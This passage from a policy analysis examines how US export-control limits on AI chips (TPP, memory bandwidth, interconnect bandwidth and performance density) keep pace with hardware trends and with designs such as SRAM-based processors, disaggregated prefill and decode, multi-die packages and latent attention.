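Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated growth rates for all 102 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, and separately for the best chip of each year. They did not estimate a rate for interconnect bandwidth, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists NVLink's speed by generation: 300 GB/s on the V100, 600 on the A100, 900 on the H100 and 1,800 on the B200. Speed therefore rose sixfold between 2017 and 2024, or about 29 per cent a year. The last column extends the growth of the best chips over five years.

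| Property | Growth per year, all chips | Growth per year, best chips | Best chips after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute throughput (16-bit) | 62.3% | 68.7% | 13.7 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 29.6% | 3.7 times |
| Interconnect bandwidth | No estimate | 29% | 3.6 times |

When a rule limits both compute and memory bandwidth, the compute limit therefore falls behind the best chips faster. The January 2026 limit of 21,000 TPP is 37.5 per cent of the TPP of Nvidia's B300, and the limit of 6,500 GB/s is 84 per cent of the highest memory bandwidth in the dataset. If the trends continued for five years and BIS changed neither limit, a version of the best chip cut down for China could keep only about 3 per cent of its TPP and 23 per cent of its memory bandwidth.

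A fixed threshold gets stricter every year relative to the best American chips, and it also catches more of the other products as they improve. A product with a tenth of the threshold's compute would reach it in under five years if its compute grew by 62.3 per cent a year, which is why BIS worried about gaming cards in 2023. A fixed threshold also denies China less as Chinese chips improve, a problem that the rolling technical threshold is meant to solve.

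Updating the level by a formula would require agreement on the growth rate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated from a more varied set of 170 devices that 16-bit performance grew 36 per cent a year. That is a factor of 4.7 over five years, compared with 11.3 at Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate for all Nvidia data-centre chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that past rates will continue, because some of the gains came from measures that may soon run out, such as using shorter number formats and putting several dies in one package. BIS has relied on judgement instead of a formula, and wrote in 2023 that it encourages its specialists and advisory committees to re-examine the controls regularly.

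### Shorter numbers

On most chips, halving the bit length doubles the speed, so TPP stays the same. The B300 is an exception because its 4-bit speed is 3.1 times its 8-bit speed.

| Bit length | Trillion operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,250 | 36,000 |
| 8 | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| 4 | 14,000 | 56,000 |

A chip's TPP is its highest figure at any bit length, so the B300's is 56,000, which it reaches at 4 bits. The often-quoted figure that the B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 depends on this 4-bit speed. At 16 bits the ratio is 15.2, and the B300's ratio to the H200 falls from 3.54 to 2.3. A developer who trains with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers gets nothing from the extra 20,000 TPP that the B300 gains at 4 bits.

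Weighting by bit length does prevent a much larger distortion. Nvidia has advertised a thousandfold gain in AI performance over eight years, from 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, with sparse matrices, on the B200. TPP would record a gain of about 130 times, because it excludes the doubling from sparsity and counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one.

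The weighting by bit length understates what a chip can do when a model works just as well with shorter numbers. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 can perform 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits but 1,200 trillion at 4 bits, if its circuits support that length. A developer who moves from 16 bits to 4 without losing accuracy can run four times as many steps of the model with the same TPP. This loosens the threshold fourfold, although the rule and the chip's rating haven't changed. The loosening can't continue for long, because accuracy suffers as numbers get shorter and 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

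Storing a model's weights in fewer bits weakens a memory bandwidth limit in the same way. A model with 35 billion weights takes up 70 GB at 16 bits but 17.5 GB at 4 bits. A chip at the April 2025 limit of 1,400 GB/s could read the 4-bit version in 12.5 milliseconds, faster than an H200 reads the 16-bit version (14.6 milliseconds). Owners of H200s can use 4-bit weights too, so the American lead remains, but a limit meant to keep a particular capability out of reach stops working.

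### Chips that keep the model on the die

The American companies Groq and Cerebras make chips that store a model in SRAM, which sits on the processor die and is faster but bulkier than DRAM. A Groq processor has no DRAM for model weights, but it can read its SRAM at about 150,000 GB/s, roughly 30 times the memory bandwidth of an H200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts only traffic with DRAM towards total DRAM bandwidth, so a processor that uses only SRAM scores zero. Such a chip would fall under the 6,500 GB/s limit, and lowering the limit would not catch it, because the fault is in the definition. The summary of the January 2026 rule restricts the lenient treatment to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. If BIS holds to that, nobody can design a new SRAM chip to exploit the gap, but the gap would remain in any later rule that copied the definition.

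SRAM chips are still subject to the limits on TPP and performance density, and their weakness is that a large model has to be split across several of them. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) estimates that a model with 70 billion weights needs four of Cerebras's wafer-sized processors or hundreds of Groq's. Hundreds of chips have to exchange data constantly, so a limit on interconnect bandwidth would restrict at least the use of small SRAM chips for large models, which the memory limit misses.

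The meaning of memory bandwidth is changing for ordinary GPUs as well. Adiletta and colleagues ran a model with 70 billion weights on four H100s and found that decode used only 32 per cent of the chips' peak memory bandwidth. In separate tests, an H100 reached its full bandwidth only when it was processing more than about 1 GB of data at a time. Each step of a model takes a fixed time to start, and each chip has less data to read per step as developers store weights in fewer bits and spread the model over more chips. For example, one of the large matrices in Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 168 million weights. If it is stored at 4 bits per weight and divided among eight chips, each chip holds 10.5 MB, which an H100 could read in about 3 microseconds. Starting the step can take just as long, and faster memory doesn't reduce that start-up time.

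Adiletta and colleagues designed a chip to avoid this waste. It fetches, computes and communicates in separate pipelines, so that none of them has to wait for the others at every step. It also gives 70 to 80 per cent of its power to the memory connections, compared with 30 to 40 per cent on current accelerators. In simulation, a system of these chips generated tokens up to 45 times as fast as H100s with the same power budget, though this is a best case and the chip has not been built. Each package would hold eight small memory stacks of 256 GB/s, or 2,048 GB/s in total, which is less than a third of the January 2026 limit. The speed comes from using many packages efficiently, which a limit on each package's bandwidth does not measure.

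### Separate hardware for prefill and decode

For years, each new data-centre GPU could do more arithmetic than the last and had faster memory and faster links. A high TPP was therefore a fair sign of fast decode, even though arithmetic isn't what makes decode fast. TPP is a poor guide to decode speed for the H20, because of an export rule, and designers are now making other chips for which this is true for commercial reasons.

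Adiletta and colleagues found that an H100 drew an average of 634 watts during prefill and 240 watts during decode, when most of its arithmetic units were largely idle. Operators have an incentive to run the two phases on different machines because they can then buy cheaper hardware for each. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a chip for prefill, the Rubin CPX, which has high arithmetic throughput and uses graphics memory instead of HBM. SPAD, a research design, pairs a prefill chip that has large matrix units and cheap memory with a decode chip that has fast memory and less arithmetic capacity.

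Suppose a company sells a prefill chip with a TPP of 40,000 and 2,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and a decode chip with a TPP of 2,300, a large die and 8,000 GB/s. A compute limit like that of October 2023 stops only the prefill chip, and a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s stops only the decode chip. A rule that covers only chips above both limits stops neither, which repeats the mistake of 2022 with different parameters. To stop both, a rule must cover any chip above either limit.

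Blocking only prefill chips or only decode chips may still have some value, since the buyer has to find that type elsewhere. That might not be hard for China. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000 and only 3,200 GB/s of memory bandwidth, so a Chinese operator could use it for prefill and pair it with imported decode chips.

### What counts as one chip

The January 2026 definition of interconnect bandwidth excludes connections to other chips in the same package. This was a small exception when most GPUs had one die. Nvidia's Blackwell generation has two large dies joined by a fast private connection. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat the pair as a single GPU, as programmers do.

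The exception matters more as packages grow. Suppose a designer puts four processors, each with 900 GB/s of links, in one package that also has 900 GB/s of links to the outside. The package can do four times as much arithmetic as one of the original processors, but its rated interconnect bandwidth is the same because the rating no longer includes traffic among the four dies.

Cerebras goes furthest in this, making a single processor from a whole silicon wafer. Golden and colleagues put the peak throughput of its CS-3 at roughly a hundred times that of an Nvidia GPU. Most of the traffic that a cluster of GPUs would send through cables stays on the wafer, where no interconnect limit applies. TPP avoids this problem because it counts arithmetic wherever the designer puts it. The CS-3 is far above every TPP threshold, and its performance density is close to the H100's.

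Rack-scale systems also blur the boundary of a chip, because programmers can treat the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 almost as one processor. A B200 has 1,800 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth whether it is linked in a group of eight or 72, so this figure does not show the size of the group. TPP, by contrast, can again be meaningfully added across chips. According to CustomsMobile, which reproduces the regulations, licence applicants must sum the TPP of every integrated circuit in an export item. At about 36,000 each, 72 GPUs have a total TPP of about 2.6 million, so five such racks would exceed the 12 million threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

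Interconnect bandwidth also tells less about small exchanges as it rises. To keep a link busy, a chip must have enough data in transit to cover the delay before a reply arrives:

data in transit = bandwidth × round-trip delay

*Purlin* (2026), a study of communication software for GPUs, gives the A100's one-way bandwidth as 300 GB/s and its measured round-trip delay as 2.2 microseconds. The product of the two, about 660 kilobytes, is the amount of data that must be in transit to use the link fully. By the Blackwell generation, one-way bandwidth had tripled to 900 GB/s and the data needed in transit had risen to about 2 megabytes, so the delay can hardly have improved. In the earlier example of single-user decode, each chip sent 46 kilobytes, which is too little to use the older link fully, let alone the newer one.

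### Training that communicates less, models that communicate more

How much the links matter depends on how developers train and on what they build, and the two have been pulling in opposite directions.

In ordinary data parallelism, groups of chips exchange gradients after every step. For a model with 70 billion weights, each exchange is 140 GB. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each group train alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. With one exchange every 500 steps, the average falls to 0.28 GB per step, so developers could spread a training run over distant data centres with fairly slow connections. But each group still has to hold the model and divide it among its own chips, so DiLoCo does little to reduce the traffic over NVLink. DiLoCo is a bigger problem for controls that try to limit training by limiting the size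 of a single site.

Mixture-of-experts models depend more on the links between chips. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of the 256 experts in a layer, so the average expert processes only one token in 32. Counting only the time it takes to read the weights, an H200 needs about 206 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy during decode with a conventional model. With DeepSeek-V3, it would need roughly 32 times as many, or 6,600. No single chip can serve that many users, so operators put the experts on different chips and pool the users of all the chips.

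*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* reports that when enough users' requests are pooled, the experts in a mixture-of-experts model do as much arithmetic per byte as the layers of a conventional model. The paper concludes that designers should focus on high-bandwidth interconnects and on balancing the work among experts. The main bottleneck has moved from memory to the links between chips. An interconnect threshold that would barely have affected the models of 2022 could therefore seriously slow those of 2026, even if the chips stayed the same.

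### How latent attention moved the bottleneck

The same paper has a more striking example of a model's design changing what a hardware limit does. Attention is the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens, which during decode it reads from the key-value cache. In the original design, multi-head attention, dozens of "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own entries in the cache. The chip uses each 16-bit number it reads in only one multiply-accumulate, so it does two operations for every two bytes, an arithmetic intensity of 1.

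DeepSeek's *latent attention* stores one compressed record per token that all the heads share. Each of DeepSeek-V3's 128 heads uses most of the numbers in the record twice, once to compute how relevant the earlier token is and once to retrieve its content. Each use takes a multiplication and an addition, which makes 512 operations per two-byte number, or 256 per byte. The actual figure is closer to 240 because some of the numbers record only the token's position and are used once. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* likewise finds that latent attention has more than 100 times the arithmetic intensity of multi-head attention.

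The roofline model shows the effect on the H100 and the H20 by taking the lower of each chip's compute limit and memory limit. The figures are the highest attainable speeds for the attention step alone, in trillions of operations per second.

| Type of attention | Operations per byte | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 1 | 3.35 | 4 |
| Latent | 240 | 804 | 148 |

Whether the H20 or the H100 is faster depends on the type of attention the model uses. The H20 is 19 per cent faster with multi-head attention, but the H100 is more than five times as fast with latent attention, because the H20 is then limited by its arithmetic throughput.

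This reversal applies only to attention. A single user with a short conversation still waits mostly for the chip to read the model's weights from memory, and the H20 keeps its lead there. Attention matters more when many people hold long conversations, which is how operators of reasoning models earn their money. For that kind of service, latent attention makes a TPP limit somewhat more effective again and a memory limit somewhat less so. Developers also choose designs that suit the hardware they can get, so if the rules made memory bandwidth scarce in China, Chinese developers would have one more reason to adopt models that need less of it.

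### Stacked dies and older factories

As worded, the rule's performance density formula counts the area of all the logic dies with non-planar transistors, so when a manufacturer stacks such dies, the area is their sum rather than the space the stack takes up. Two stacked dies of 400 square millimetres each count as 800, just as they would side by side. Stacking arithmetic units therefore doesn't raise a chip's performance density, even though it fits twice as many into the same space and shortens the distance that data has to travel.

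Stacking memory could make a chip better while lowering its performance density. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,300 and a die of 400 square millimetres has a density of 5.75, so it falls under 3A090.b. Suppose a second die of the same size, filled with SRAM and made with an older non-planar process, is added underneath. If this die counts as logic, the density drops to 2.9 and the chip no longer falls under 3A090 at all. The chip would also decode faster, because more of the model's data would be stored close to the circuits that use it. BIS could close this gap by counting only the dies that perform the arithmetic, but designers can mix memory and arithmetic on one die, as Groq does.

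Density also overstates what a newer manufacturing process does for the user. *Defying Moore*, an article from a magazine for computer scientists, estimates by how much. Moving a design from a 12-nanometre to a 3-nanometre process fits 6.7 times as many arithmetic units into the same area and lets them run 2.165 times as fast, so TPP per square millimetre rises 14.5-fold. Memory bandwidth doesn't change. For a language model that spends 64 per cent of its time on arithmetic, 26 per cent waiting for memory and 10 per cent on fixed delays, the gain is:

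1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9

The 2.6 figure is based on the assumption that the delays shrink with the square root of the added circuitry. In tests on existing chips, speed also rose less than performance density. From the V100 to the A100, performance density rose about 2.5-fold, while measured training speeds rose 1.2- to 2.2-fold, depending on the model being trained.

*Defying Moore* also presents a modelled chip, Galileo, that outperforms both the A100 and the H100 despite using a 12-nanometre process. Galileo leaves out circuits that AI doesn't need, such as those for 64-bit arithmetic, and sends data to the arithmetic units before it is requested. Using the freed space for more arithmetic units would raise performance density, which the rule measures, but sending data early makes the chip faster without changing its density. Nobody has built Galileo, and the comparison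 covers only single chips and mostly older AI models. It is therefore better evidence that a density limit can miss a good design than that 12-nanometre chips will soon replace Nvidia's.

### One metric or several

Because architectures vary so much, some analysts would drop the common measure and track each architecture by whatever limits it: DRAM bandwidth for GPUs, on-chip bandwidth and capacity for SRAM designs, and the links between chips for systems that need hundreds of them. Golden and colleagues' comparison of eight platforms supports this approach. The best platform changed with the size of the model, the length of the text and the number of users, and the manufacturers' tools defined memory bandwidth use differently.

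Using a separate test for each architecture suits a forecaster better than a regulator. A regulator would first have to assign every chip to an architecture, and companies would argue for whichever test their chips passed. They would constantly dispute how to classify hybrid chips. No test would cover a new kind of chip until BIS wrote one, and BIS took a year to react even to a simple cut in link speed.

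A general metric is harder to evade by changing a chip's design. TPP applies to a GPU, a wafer-scale chip and a rack, and so would Hawkins and Vuduc's information-based measure. Both count the work a processor can do, regardless of where its data is stored, so neither distinguishes a chip that decodes quickly from one that spends most of its time waiting for data.

A compromise would be to keep general metrics but define them by function. Golden and colleagues did this when they compared memory systems, counting whichever memory holds the model's weights, which is SRAM for Groq and Cerebras and DRAM for the others. Such a rule would give Groq's processor a memory bandwidth of 150,000 GB/s instead of zero. It would also need a minimum memory size, because every GPU has some SRAM in its caches and a small enough model would fit there. The A100's largest cache holds 40 MB. A Groq chip holds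 roughly 240 MB, if it takes 576 of them to store 70 billion weights at 16 bits. The minimum would have to fall between those two figures, and BIS would have to raise it as caches grow.
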